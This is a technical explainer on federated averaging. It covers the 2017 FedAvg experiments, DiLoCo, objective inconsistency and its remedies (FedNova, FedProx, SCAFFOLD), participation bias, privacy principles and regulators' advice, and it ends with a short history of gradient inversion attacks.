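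Every round of FedAvg gives the clients a common starting point, so the favourable case applies. The test is still an easy one, because both samples came from the same mix of digits. When clients have different data, local training moves their models in different directions, and long training can move them far apart.

### The 2017 experiments

McMahan and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models to see how many rounds FedAvg saves. They counted the rounds a model needed to reach a target accuracy on test data, tried 11 to 13 learning rates for most settings, and reported the best result. These counts exclude the extra rounds a federation would spend if it had to find its learning rate by training.

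The digit experiments used 100 clients with 600 images each, and 10 clients took part in each round. In one version, the researchers shuffled the images before distributing them. In the other, they sorted the images by digit and gave each client two blocks of 300, so most clients had images of only two digits. They trained the 1.66-million-parameter network described earlier, with a target of 99% accuracy.

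The Shakespeare experiment divided the text of the plays by speaking role, with each of the 1,146 roles as a client. Some roles have only a few lines and others very many. The model had to predict the next character of a line, and the target accuracy was 54%. The comparison used the same text, shuffled and divided evenly. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach the target.

| Setting | Digits, shuffled | Digits, two per client | Shakespeare, shuffled and even | Shakespeare, by role |
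|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD (E = 1, B = ∞) | 626 | 483 | 2,488 | 3,906 |
| E = 5, B = ∞ | 179 | 1,000 | 613 | 597 |
| E = 1, B = 50 | 65 | 600 | 1,635 | 549 |
| E = 1, B = 10 | 34 | 350 | 460 | 164 |
| E = 5, B = 50 | 29 | 334 | 401 | 152 |
| E = 5, B = 10 | 20 | 229 | 192 | 41 |

On shuffled digits, FedAvg needed 20 rounds, compared with 626 for FedSGD. At four bytes per parameter, one copy of the model takes up 6.7 MB, so a client that took part in one round out of ten would have uploaded about 13 MB under FedAvg and 420 MB under FedSGD. It would also have done less computation under FedAvg, because 20 rounds of five passes make 100 passes over the data, compared with 626 under FedSGD.

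The gain was much smaller when each client had two digits. The number of rounds fell from 483 with FedSGD to 229 with five local passes per round, so a selected client did more than twice as much computation in total. Some settings in the table needed more rounds than FedSGD. The best result on this split was 173 rounds, with twenty passes and batches of 10. McMahan and colleagues considered it impressive that averaging helped at all when the clients had trained on entirely different pairs of digits.

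The Shakespeare results showed the opposite pattern. FedAvg cut the rounds from 3,906 to 41, a factor of 95, when the data was divided naturally by role, but only from 2,488 to 192, a factor of 13, when it was divided evenly. McMahan and colleagues conjectured that the large roles caused the difference, because a client with a lot of text gains more from extra local training.

The largest test used 10 million public posts from a social network. Each of the more than 500,000 authors was a client with at most 5,000 words of text, and 200 clients took part in each round. The model predicted the next word from a vocabulary of 10,000. FedSGD took 820 rounds to reach 10.5% accuracy on posts by authors outside the training data, and FedAvg took 35.

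Experiments on a fourth dataset, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, compared FedAvg and FedSGD with ordinary SGD on pooled data. In a federation, each step of ordinary SGD would need a round of communication. Ordinary SGD took 99,000 steps to reach 85% accuracy, while FedAvg took 2,000 rounds and FedSGD never reached that accuracy.

### What the results imply for C, E and B

Reducing the batch size B adds local steps without adding arithmetic, because a client still makes the same number of passes over its data. It adds almost no computing time either, as long as the batches are large enough to keep the client's processor busy. McMahan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning B first.

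Adding clients to a round helped less than adding local steps. With E = 5 and B = 10, the digit network reached its target in 50 rounds with one client per round, 18 with ten and 16 with all 100. On the two-digit split it needed 956, 206 and 97 rounds, although 50 clients needed 261, more than ten did. McMahan and colleagues settled on C = 0.1. In large systems C is too small to be a useful setting, so engineers choose the number of clients directly. The Japanese Gboard run, for example, used 6,500 phones per round, about 0.02% of the phones available at some point.

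More local passes do not always help. With very large E, the Shakespeare model stopped improving or got worse. The digit network did not have this problem. The word model did slightly better with one pass than with five. McMahan and colleagues suggested reducing local work late in training, much as engineers lower the learning rate.

### The weights went untested

The digit and CIFAR-10 experiments provide no evidence about data-size weights. Every client had the same number of examples, so n_k/n equalled 1/K. According to a footnote, which gives no figures, unbalanced versions were slightly easier for FedAvg.

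Clients had unequal amounts of data in the Shakespeare and social-network experiments, but the researchers used data-size weights throughout. Neither the main text nor the appendix includes a run with equal weights. Comparing the two versions of the Shakespeare data cannot replace such a run, because they differ both in how evenly the text is divided and in how similar the clients are. The paper is good evidence that local steps reduce the number of rounds, but the support for the weights comes from the derivation from the pooled objective and from later studies that compare weighting schemes directly.

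### Optimisers on the server

In plain FedAvg, the server replaces the old model with the average of the new ones. Many current systems instead treat the average update as an estimate of the direction to move in and pass it to an optimiser on the server, an approach called FedOpt. An inner optimiser runs on each client, and an outer one runs on the server once per round. Plain averaging is the special case in which the outer optimiser is SGD with a learning rate of 1.

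A common choice for the outer optimiser is momentum, which adds part of the previous movement to the new one. In the hospital example with one local step and without momentum, the first round moves the model by 0.35, from 2 to 2.35, and the second by 0.175, to 2.525. If the server also adds half of the previous movement, the second round moves the model by 0.35, to the best value, 2.7. The third round then overshoots to 2.875, and later rounds bring the model back. Momentum speeds up a slow approach but adds another setting to tune.

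### The same idea inside and between data centres

The best-known recent use of this scheme, which has little to do with private data, is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a Google method for training large language models on groups of chips with slow connections between them. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces it to FedAvg. Each group takes H steps with the optimiser AdamW on its own share of the data, and the server applies Nesterov momentum, a variant of the momentum above, to the average update. The groups therefore communicate about 1/H as often as in conventional training, where they combine gradients at every step. Unlike standard FedOpt, DiLoCo lets each group keep AdamW's memory from one round to the next. According to the same paper, communicating less often makes the average worse.

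The first DiLoCo experiments trained models with 60 to 400 million parameters on up to eight processors, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026). A later system called Photon used a similar configuration for models of up to 7 billion parameters, across as many as five sites on different continents.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the requirement that all groups finish together. McMahan, the first author of the 2017 paper, is among the advisers on the project. Their server merges whatever has arrived, so it faces the problem of missing clients again, and it also uses a form of data-size weights. A group's weight is

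tokens × (tokens / steps),

where both numbers count its work since it last received an update, and a token is a word or part of a word. If every group uses the same batch size, the weight is proportional to the amount of data that the group has processed. If two groups have processed a million tokens each, one in 10 steps and the other in 20, the first gets twice the weight, on the view that a contribution spread over fewer steps is of higher quality. FedAvg counts the examples that a client holds, whereas this formula counts work done.

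Their experiments also measured how much merging too few models lowers scores. Eight groups of chips with different speeds trained a model with 2 billion parameters. When the server waited for all eight, the model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks and 37.6 on image benchmarks, but the chips did no useful work 16% of the time. When the server merged as soon as any one group reported, no time was wasted, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Waiting briefly after the first report raised them to 55.3 and 37.0, still with no wasted time.

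In a larger test, with 5 billion parameters and simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, the decoupled method spent 88% of machine time on useful work, against 58% for conventional training, and the benchmark scores were about the same. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. These are strong results for model averaging at a much larger scale than the 2017 experiments. They do not show how well it works with heterogeneous clients, because a single operator has all the data and decides which data each group gets.

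### Fine-tuning and phones

Organisations that want a language model to work on their own records usually fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on those records. NVIDIA (2026) has published a guide to doing this across several data holders with its federated learning software, FLARE, for models that handle both images and text. The main obstacle is the size of these models. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, and sending it once would take almost four hours at 1 MB/s, the upper end of the upload speeds that McMahan and colleagues assumed in 2017. Engineers often freeze the original model and train a small set of added parameters, so that the clients exchange only those.

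On phones, the synchronised round has become a bottleneck. Daly and colleagues report that one English model for Gboard trained for 8,616 rounds over 85 days. Meta's Papaya system lets each phone upload its result when it is ready, instead of waiting for a full group, and the server weights each result as it merges it. Google's newer system moves the training to its servers, which also removes much of the sampling problem. In the Japanese comparison, the phones uploaded encrypted data once, over about six days, and the server then scheduled all 17.8 million uploads for training without favouring phones that were often available. Google has so far used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters.

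## When uneven local work changes the objective that is being solved

A client with more data usually takes more local steps in a round, so under FedAvg its data size counts twice, in its weight and in the length of its update. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* that FedAvg then converges to the solution of a different objective from the one the engineer chose, a fault they called objective inconsistency.

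### Why data size counts twice

Suppose that client k takes u_k local steps with a very small learning rate η. Its model barely moves during the round, so every step uses nearly the same gradient, and its update is approximately −η u_k ∇F_k(w_t). The server multiplies each update by n_k/n and adds them up:

w_{t+1} ≈ w_t − η Σ_k (n_k/n) u_k ∇F_k(w_t).

This is a gradient step on an objective in which client k has the weight

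n_k u_k / Σ_j n_j u_j

instead of n_k/n. When every client uses the same number of passes E and the same batch size B, u_k is E n_k/B. The factor E/B cancels, which leaves

n_k² / Σ_j n_j².

The three hospitals have intended weights of 10%, 30% and 60%. Squaring their example counts changes the weights to 2%, 20% and 78%.

Wang and colleagues proved a general version that also covers neural networks. Under FedAvg, the gradient of the intended objective shrinks during training but stops at a level above zero. That level is the product of two quantities, which measure how far the effective weights are from the intended ones and how much the clients' gradients differ. The error disappears if all clients take the same number of steps with the same optimiser. It also disappears if their local objectives are identical, so a trial run on data shuffled across clients will not reveal it.

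Data size is only one reason clients take different numbers of steps. If the server gives each round a fixed length of time, a client with a faster processor takes more steps and counts for more. Wang and colleagues found that the error remains even when the number of steps varies at random from round to round.

Momentum on the clients makes the imbalance worse, because clients that take more steps accumulate more of it. With a momentum factor of 0.9, reset at the start of each round, 1, 3 and 6 steps have effective lengths of 1, 5.6 and 17.8 under Wang and colleagues' formula. Client C's weight would rise from 78% to 86%.

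### The hospitals with one, three and six steps

Let each hospital make one pass over its data in batches of 100, so that client A takes one step, client B three and client C six. Assume that every step uses the client's exact gradient and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step then removes a tenth of the distance between the client's model and its own best value m_k. After u_k steps the update is

[1 − 0.9^{u_k}] × (m_k − w).

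The factor in square brackets is 0.1 for client A, 0.271 for client B and 0.469 for client C. Multiplying by the data-size weights gives 0.01, 0.0813 and 0.2811. Training stops moving where the weighted updates cancel, which is at

w = (0.0813 × 1 + 0.2811 × 4) / (0.01 + 0.0813 + 0.2811) = 3.24.

The data-size objective is lowest at 2.7, where the average loss per patient is 1.31. At 3.24, the average loss is 1.45. Moving from 2.7 to 3.24 raises the loss on client A's patients from 3.65 to 5.24 and lowers the loss on client C's from 0.85 to 0.29.

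A smaller learning rate does not help. Training settles at 3.32 with a learning rate of 0.01, and at 3.33, the value that the squared counts predict, in the limit of very small steps. The learning rate mainly affects how fast a model settles, as *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling* (2025) also notes, so a larger one can bring the model to the wrong point sooner.

The effect may explain part of the gap in the seizure-prediction study, where one of four clients held 77% of the examples. If all four used the same batch size and small steps, squaring the counts would have given that client more than 90% of the weight.

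### Dividing each update by its number of steps

The most direct remedy is to have every client take the same number of steps, for example by making each client's batch size proportional to the size of its dataset. With three steps each, the hospitals settle at exactly 2.7. However, fast clients may sit idle while slow ones finish.

Wang and colleagues proposed a method that lets the step counts differ, called FedNova (federated normalised averaging). The server divides each update by the client's number of steps before averaging, then multiplies the result by the average number of steps so that the model still moves a useful distance:

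w_{t+1} = w_t + (Σ_j (n_j/n) u_j) × Σ_k (n_k/n) (w^k − w_t)/u_k.

Here w^k is the model that client k returns. The average number of steps in the example is 4.6, so the server multiplies client A's update by 4.6, client B's by 1.53 and client C's by 0.77.

FedNova settles at 2.56 in the example, which is much closer to the correct value of 2.7 than 3.24 is. It falls short because a client's steps get shorter as it nears its own best value, so dividing client C's update by six corrects slightly too much. The error shrinks with the learning rate, and at 0.01 the result is 2.69, so it helps to lower the learning rate towards the end of training when using FedNova.

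The method adds almost no overhead, since each client only has to report one more number or do the division itself. But the divisor must be correct. With the momentum described above, the server would have to divide by 1, 5.6 and 17.8, not by 1, 3 and 6.

Wang and colleagues tested FedNova on CIFAR-10 photographs, divided among 16 clients with very different mixtures of classes. Each client made two passes over its data per round, so the client with the least data took 16 steps and the one with the most took 408. After 100 rounds, FedAvg reached a test accuracy of 60.7% and FedNova 66.3%. When the clients used momentum, FedAvg reached 65.3% and FedNova 73.3%. They had tuned the learning rate for FedAvg and reused it for FedNova, so the comparison did not favour their own method.

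### Client drift

With equal step counts, each client still moves towards the best model for its own data during local training, and on heterogeneous data those models are far apart. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, called this client drift and showed that it slows FedAvg even when every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients.

The problem does not appear in the hospital example because all three losses have the same curvature. Suppose that errors at client A count four times as much, so that its local objective is 4w²/2. The best w for the data-size objective falls to 2.08. Training settles at that value with one step per client, at 2.45 with six steps each, and at 2.7 with very many. Client A's steeper loss makes its model move quickly at first, but the model soon reaches client A's own best value and stops, while the others continue to move.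 After enough steps, the server is averaging the three hospitals' separate answers. FedNova does not help here, because every client has taken the same number of steps.

Drift forces engineers to use fewer local steps or a smaller learning rate, which gives up some of the communication that FedAvg saves.

### A penalty for moving away: FedProx

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed to hold each client near the model it received. Under their method, FedProx, client k minimises

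F_k(w) + (μ/2) ‖w − w_t‖²,

where ‖w − w_t‖² is the squared distance from the shared model and the engineer chooses μ. Each local step becomes

w ← w − η [∇F_k(w) + μ (w − w_t)].

FedProx's penalty pulls a client back harder the further it has moved from the global model, so each extra step adds less. The method also accepts partial work from slow clients, whose results a standard system might discard.

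In the hospital example with one, three and six steps, μ = 1 moves the end point only from 3.24 to 3.15. At μ = 9 it reaches 2.7, but only because each client gets as far as the penalty allows in its first step and then stays there. The model then covers 10% of the remaining distance per round, compared with 37% under FedAvg. Wang and colleagues proved in general that a larger μ reduces the inconsistency but slows training.

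FedProx needs no extra communication and no stored state on the client between rounds, but μ has to be tuned. Li, Sahu and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1, and the best values for different datasets spanned that whole range. They suggest raising μ by 0.1 whenever the loss rises and lowering it by 0.1 after five rounds of falling loss.

Their main result was an average gain of 22 percentage points in test accuracy over FedAvg when 90% of the selected clients were too slow to finish and FedAvg discarded all their work. Some of the gain came from keeping the partial results, which any averaging method could do. They also tuned the learning rate for FedAvg with one local pass and then used that rate with 20 passes, which probably put FedAvg at a disadvantage.

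### Correction terms: SCAFFOLD

SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, estimates each client's drift and subtracts it. Each client keeps a correction term c_k, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server keeps their average c, an estimate of the gradient of the whole objective. A local step is

w ← w − η [∇F_k(w) − c_k + c].

At the end of the round, the client sets c_k either to the average of the gradients it has just computed or to a fresh gradient at the shared model. The second option requires another pass over its data.

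At w = 2, the three hospitals have gradients of 2, 1 and −2, and their average weighted by data size is −0.7. Client A would normally move down towards 0, but its corrected gradient is 2 − 2 − 0.7 = −0.7, so it moves up. Every hospital's corrected gradient at any w is w − 2.7, so all three move towards 2.7 however many steps each takes. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the same property for ideal correction terms in general.

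The table compares the remedies in the hospital example with a learning rate of 0.1. The SCAFFOLD figures are based on correction terms computed at the shared model.

| Method | Local steps (A, B, C) | Where training settles | Remaining distance covered per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step each | 1, 1, 1 | 2.70 | 10% |
| Three steps each | 3, 3, 3 | 2.70 | 27% |
| FedAvg | 1, 3, 6 | 3.24 | 37% |
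| FedNova | 1, 3, 6 | 2.56 | 39% |
| FedProx, μ = 1 | 1, 3, 6 | 3.15 | 30% |
| FedProx, μ = 9 | 1, 3, 6 | 2.70 | 10% |
| SCAFFOLD | 1, 3, 6 | 2.70 | 37% |

SCAFFOLD looks best here, but it needs the most communication and storage. Its correction terms are as large as the model, so they double the communication. Each client must also store its c_k between rounds, which is no use on a phone that takes part only once or twice. Unequal step counts can still cause problems when they change from round to round, and in a simulation of this case by Wang and colleagues, a closely related method called VRLSGD diverged.

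Karimireddy and colleagues tested SCAFFOLD on images of handwritten characters divided among 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. In one version the data was sorted, so each client had only a few kinds of character. In the other, 10% of the data was shuffled. They trained a linear classifier and counted the rounds it needed to reach 50% accuracy. Every client took five steps per pass, so step counts were equal and the differences in the number of rounds come from drift.

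| Passes per round | FedAvg, sorted | SCAFFOLD, sorted | FedAvg, 10% shuffled | SCAFFOLD, 10% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

On sorted data, more local work made FedAvg slower, and with more than one local pass it was slower than a method that takes a single step per round, which needed 317 rounds. A small amount of shuffling reversed this. FedProx, with μ fixed at 1, was slower than FedAvg in every setting. In a short test with a neural network, SCAFFOLD was only 1.4 points more accurate than FedAvg in both versions.

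### When the remedies beat a tuned FedAvg

Later comparisons mostly found smaller gains than the papers that introduced the methods. *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization* (Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation for SCAFFOLD. Its correction terms come from the previous round, so they are accurate only if gradients change slowly as the model moves. The maximum rate of this change is called sharpness, and SCAFFOLD's guarantees require it to be small compared with 1/(learning rate × local steps). But when a neural network trains on a hard task, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches a level set mainly by the learning rate. Khandelwal and colleagues found that this level hardly depends on the number of local steps, so the requirement fails when there are many steps.

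The experiments used small image networks on eight clients with strongly heterogeneous data and 32 local steps per round. On CIFAR-10, where sharpness rose, FedAvg had a lower training loss than SCAFFOLD in all six configurations, for example 0.70 against 0.83. On MNIST digits, where sharpness fell, SCAFFOLD had the lower loss in all six, and FedAvg's loss was at least seven times as high. The learning rate for each method was tuned separately from only three values, and FedAvg always did best with the largest, so a wider search might have favoured it further. The networks were small and used exact gradients, so it is unclear how far the result extends to larger models.

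Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026) made the most careful hospital comparison, in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*. They predicted deaths in hospital with seven methods on two federations, one of 12 care units in a single Boston hospital and one of 49 American hospitals. They tuned every method by the same rule and repeated each comparison with ten random splits of the data. SCAFFOLD had the highest AUROC in both federations, 0.886 and 0.819, but led the runner-up by at most 0.008. It worked best with plain gradient descent on the clients and a tuned learning rate.

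Other choices mattered more in the care-unit federation. Using the last model instead of the one with the best validation score lowered the AUROC by up to 0.084. Including diagnosis codes that staff assign only at discharge, too late for a real prediction, raised the AUROC by 0.038. The largest care unit had 428 times as many stays as the smallest. FedNova was designed for this situation, but Tertulino and colleagues left it out to keep the comparison focused.

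FedProx has done well on very heterogeneous data. In language-model experiments, *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026) found that it reduced perplexity relative to FedAvg by about 19% in the least heterogeneous setting and by 34% in the most heterogeneous one. SCAFFOLD was slightly worse than FedAvg in the least heterogeneous setting and 18% better in the most heterogeneous one. Most of the other methods did about as well as FedAvg or worse. In a medical benchmark, *Med-MMFL* (2026), FedProx was the best of six methods in 7 of 16 settings, mostly heterogeneous ones, while FedAvg and SCAFFOLD did best when every client had a similar mix of data. FedNova rarely ranked near the top, except on one set of brain-tumour scans, where it came first or second in six of seven configurations.

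*FedOAED* (2025) found that, with only a few clients per round, SCAFFOLD got stuck near 20% accuracy on the Shakespeare data, while FedAvg and FedNova remained stable. SCAFFOLD's correction terms are out of date for clients that have been away for many rounds.

Tuning can also matter more than the choice of method. *Debunking Optimization Myths in Federated Learning for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that FedAvg's accuracy on medical images fell from over 93% when clients used SGD to as low as 20% when they used RMSProp, another common optimiser. *Revisit the Stability of Vanilla Federated Learning Under Diverse Conditions* (2025) found that more advanced methods can outperform FedAvg, but that their best settings are hard to find, whereas FedAvg stays stable without tuning.

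An engineer should first equalise the clients' local step counts or divide each client's update by its step count, since this takes almost no extra work and fixes an error that tuning cannot remove. They can then tune the learning rate and the number of local steps for plain FedAvg. If the loss fluctuates between rounds, FedProx takes little work to add. SCAFFOLD is worth trying in a federation of a few organisations that join every round and can store their correction terms.

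### Clients that are online more often

A client's influence also depends on how many rounds it joins. *FedAVOT* (2025) distinguishes how often each client is available from how much weight it should have, and warns that ignoring the difference biases the model. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) points out that the server often does not know what determines a client's availability.

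Suppose that each client takes one step per round, that clients A and B join every round, and that client C joins half of them at random. If the server keeps the weights n_k/n without rescaling, C's average weight falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the model settles around (0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 4)/0.7 = 2.14. If the server rescales the weights over the clients that join, A and B share C's weight in the rounds that C misses. The average weights of A, B and C are then 0.175, 0.525 and 0.3, and the model settles around 1.73.

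In general, with small steps and no rescaling, a client's effective weight is proportional to

(share of rounds joined) × n_k × u_k.

The two distortions can partly cancel. A large client that does more local work but is seldom online may end up near its intended weight, and correcting only one distortion would then make the model worse.

*Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) gives a simpler case, with two equally weighted clients whose best values are 0 and 100. The right answer is 50, but FedAvg ends far from it under most combinations of availability. In the same paper's simulation of 100 clients classifying photographs of house numbers, FedAvg lost more accuracy when client availability varied more over time. Heterogeneous data and uneven participation make each other worse, as *FedeRage* (2026) also stresses, because a missing client matters only if its data differ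 from everyone else's.

The standard correction divides a client's weight by the share of rounds it joins. Client C would get a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 whenever it appears, which averages to 0.6 over all rounds, and the model settles around 2.7 again. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) analyses a related correction that removes the differences between clients caused by participation and leaves those with other causes. Dividing by availability adds noise. A client that joins 1% of rounds would have its weight multiplied by 100, so one unusual update could distort the model. Engineers can cap the multiplier, but this leaves some bias. The server must also estimate availability from its own logs, and the estimate goes out of date if participation patterns change.

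Corrections of this kind do not account for people who never enrolled. *Who Trains Matters* (2026) shows that a server can correct perfectly for participation in each round and still optimise the wrong objective if the enrolled clients do not represent the population that the model will serve.

### Finding the faults in a running system

The server can estimate the effective weights from records it usually has. For each client, it multiplies the share of rounds the client joined, its example count and its average number of local steps, then rescales the products to sum to one. A large gap between these weights and n_k/n is a warning even before anyone looks at the model. In the main example, the effective weights are 2%, 20% and 78%.

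A second sign is that the loss is unusually low on large clients and high on small ones. This alone is weak evidence, because the correct data-size solution also favours client C over client A. The engineer needs to compare the result with a run in which every client takes the same number of steps, and check whether the gap between large and small clients narrows.

Changing E gives a more specific test, because the solution of the intended objective does not depend on how many passes the clients make. If the model settles somewhere else when E changes, training is solving a different objective. With batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, the hospitals settle at 3.24 for E = 1, 2.97 for E = 5 and 2.73 for E = 20. The last figure is almost right only because the three losses have the same curvature. With the steeper loss at client A, long local training would still lead to about 2.7, but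 the right answer would be 2.08.

The cleanest check is to freeze the finished model, have every client compute its full gradient without training, and average the gradients with the weights n_k/n. The average should be close to zero. At w = 3.24 it is

0.1 × 3.24 + 0.3 × 2.24 + 0.6 × (−0.76) = 0.54,

so the model should move down. Neural networks rarely reach a gradient of exactly zero. For them, the engineer can continue training for a few dozen rounds with one step per client and a small learning rate. If the average validation loss falls while the loss on the largest clients rises, the earlier training gave those clients too much weight.

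To test for availability bias, the engineer can group clients by how many rounds they joined and compare the groups' losses on data the clients held out from training. The comparison should include clients that never trained, since they can still evaluate the model when they come online. Rarely available clients might have a higher loss only because their data are harder to predict. Raising their weights in a second run would settle this, because their loss will fall noticeably only if they had too little influence before.

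## Why the data stay with the client, and what the updates still reveal

To find the faults described above, the server has to know each client's example count, number of local steps and share of rounds. Federated learning is largely meant to limit what others learn about a client's data, so an engineer needs a reason for every item the server collects. The usual privacy argument is that the raw data never leave the client, so it is weaker for the updates, which are sent to the server.

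### The argument of 2017

McMahan and colleagues presented federated learning as an application of focused collection, also known as data minimisation, a principle they took from the White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012). According to the wording printed by CNNMoney (2012), companies should collect only as much personal data as they need for a specified purpose, and securely dispose of or de-identify the data once they no longer need them.

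Text typed on a phone includes passwords, web addresses and private conversations. With federated learning, a company can improve its keyboard model without collecting that text. The server receives only an update for improving the current model, so the update doesn't need to be kept after the server applies it.

McMahan and colleagues also argued that removing names from a central dataset is not enough, because someone can re-identify people by linking its records to other data. With federated learning, an attacker has to break into the device, whereas a central dataset can also be attacked in the cloud. The server does not need to know who sent which update, so clients could send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. This anonymity is weaker in a small federation with data-size weights, because each update has to arrive with its n_k. Anyone who knows roughly how large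 the three hospitals are could use the counts 100, 300 and 600 to match each update to its hospital.

By the data processing inequality from information theory, an update cannot contain more information about a client's data than the raw data do. This is the most general claim McMahan and colleagues make, and they expected updates to contain much less. The inequality only sets an upper limit, however, and updates can be large. In the digit experiments, each client had 600 images of 784 pixels, or 470,400 numbers, and returned a network with 1,663,370 parameters.

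Even a tiny update can reveal an exact figure about a client's data. In the example round, the server sent out w = 2 with a learning rate of 0.5, and client A returned −1. The server can work out that client A's gradient was 2, so its average stay was 2 − 2 = 0 nights. Client A has 100 patients, so this figure describes a group, but if it had only one patient, the figure would be that patient's length of stay.

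McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that clients still have to trust the server to some extent, and that the privacy benefit depends on what the updates contain. As a bad case, they described a simple text model that only registers which words occur. The gradient for a word is non-zero only if the client used that word, so the update shows the server which words the person typed. They considered the sum of many gradients from a dense neural network harder to extract information from, but still open to attack.

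### From one principle to four

Google researchers later divided the privacy argument into several principles, which *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) credits to Kallista Bonawitz and colleagues. One of these, data minimisation, governs how a computation runs. Clients send only what the specific computation needs, the server combines the updates as early as possible, and everyone deletes what they no longer need. As few people as possible have access at each stage.

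Anonymous aggregation requires that no one person's data have more than a small, limited influence on the released result. If one patient of client C had stayed 304 nights instead of 4, the best w for the data-size objective would rise from 2.7 to 3.0. Someone who knew the other 999 records could then work out that patient's stay from the model alone. A language model that has memorised a phone number also violates this requirement, even if the server never saw the message that contained the number.

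A system can satisfy either data minimisation or anonymous aggregation without the other. A hospital group that pooled all its records in one database and published only well-protected statistics would achieve anonymous aggregation without much data minimisation. Plain federated averaging minimises the data it collects but does not ensure that the resulting model is anonymous. The two principles also protect against different people. Data minimisation limits what people with access to the server can learn, and only a few employees should have that access. Anonymous aggregation limits what people can learn from the finished model, which almost anyone can examine if a company installs it on millions of phones.

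Transparency and consent require that people know what a system does with their data and can agree or refuse. Privacy technology cannot replace consent, although a system that can only do one thing with the data is easier to explain. Verifiability, which Daly and colleagues listed as a separate principle in 2024, requires that users and outside auditors be able to check the operator's privacy claims. The table gives their assessment of federated learning as companies practised it from 2017 to 2020.

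| Principle | Question it answers | Practice in 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Who can see what during the computation? | Raw data stayed on the device and the server averaged updates at once, but a dishonest server could examine single updates |
| Anonymous aggregation | What does the released result reveal about one person? | No formal guarantee |
| Transparency and consent | Do people know about the use of their data, and can they refuse? | Users could decline, and could in principle inspect the program on their device |
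| Verifiability | Can outsiders check the claims? | Outsiders could read open-source code, but could hardly confirm which code a device was running |

The principles apply differently to hospitals, because a hospital has to see its patients' records to treat them, and patients trust it to use the records properly. In a federation of hospitals, data minimisation therefore limits what the server and the other hospitals learn.

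### What regulators credit and what they warn about

In June 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, and Spain's data protection agency assessed federated learning under EU law in a joint report, the EDPS's *TechDispatch #1/2025*. The report describes the technology and is not an EDPS policy position.

In the full text (European Union, 2025), the two authorities say federated learning supports data minimisation because clients send parameters instead of whole datasets. An organisation that keeps its records can better control access to them and prevent others from unlawfully reusing them for a new purpose. For health records and other especially sensitive data, local processing makes it easier to justify a project as proportionate. People whose data stay on their own devices may also find it easier to see what happens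 to the data, which simplifies consent. Because there is no central store, a single breach is very unlikely to expose everyone's data.

These benefits come from moving less data. Each client still trains on as much data as before, so it needs a legal basis for the training and has to inform people and protect the data.

The European Union report mainly warns against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous. An update or model may legally count as personal data if someone could extract information about a person from it. The authorities want organisations to assess this risk case by case, at the design stage. In a federated project, the assessment has to cover the final model, as in a centralised project, and also the models or updates that clients exchange. The authorities expected reconstructing training data from updates to be complicated and to work for only a fraction of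 the data, but they still recommended adding other protections.

The authorities also suggest that the server could request statistics about each local dataset and use them to decide how much weight a client gets, because nobody can compare records across clients to check their quality. This makes data minimisation harder, since every such statistic is further information that leaves the client.

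The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gave similar advice in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post on the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit blog. It recommends a formal impact assessment that considers what an attacker could learn from a single client's update, from changes in the model over time or by tampering with the model. If updates might indirectly identify people, the ICO advises combining federated learning with other techniques, such as differential privacy, which adds noise to hide any one person's influence. It warns that added noise does not automatically make a result anonymous. It also recommends a "motivated intruder" test at every stage to check whether a determined person could use the means available to identify someone.

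### How an update can give data away

Anyone who has the model can compute the gradient that a given example would produce. An attacker who also has a client's gradient can therefore search for examples that would have produced it. Researchers call this gradient inversion.

Averaging makes it harder to search for the examples behind an update. Client B's average of 1 night fits 300 patients who each stayed one night, but it also fits 150 who went home the same day and 150 who stayed two nights. The hospital model has one parameter, so its update reveals only one average. A neural network has millions of parameters, and the gradient for each is a different average over the same examples. Together, these averages may fit only one plausible set of examples.

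Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, trace the reconstruction of training data from gradients to Zhu, Liu and Han, who in 2019 started from random data and adjusted it until it produced the gradients they had observed. Other groups improved the technique in 2020, mainly for images. Text was harder because one wrong word can change the meaning of a sentence, while a slightly wrong pixel hardly matters. The first attack designed for language models followed in 2021. By 2024, an attack could recover up to 128 sentences almost exactly from one client's gradient. It failed once the text contained about as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model.

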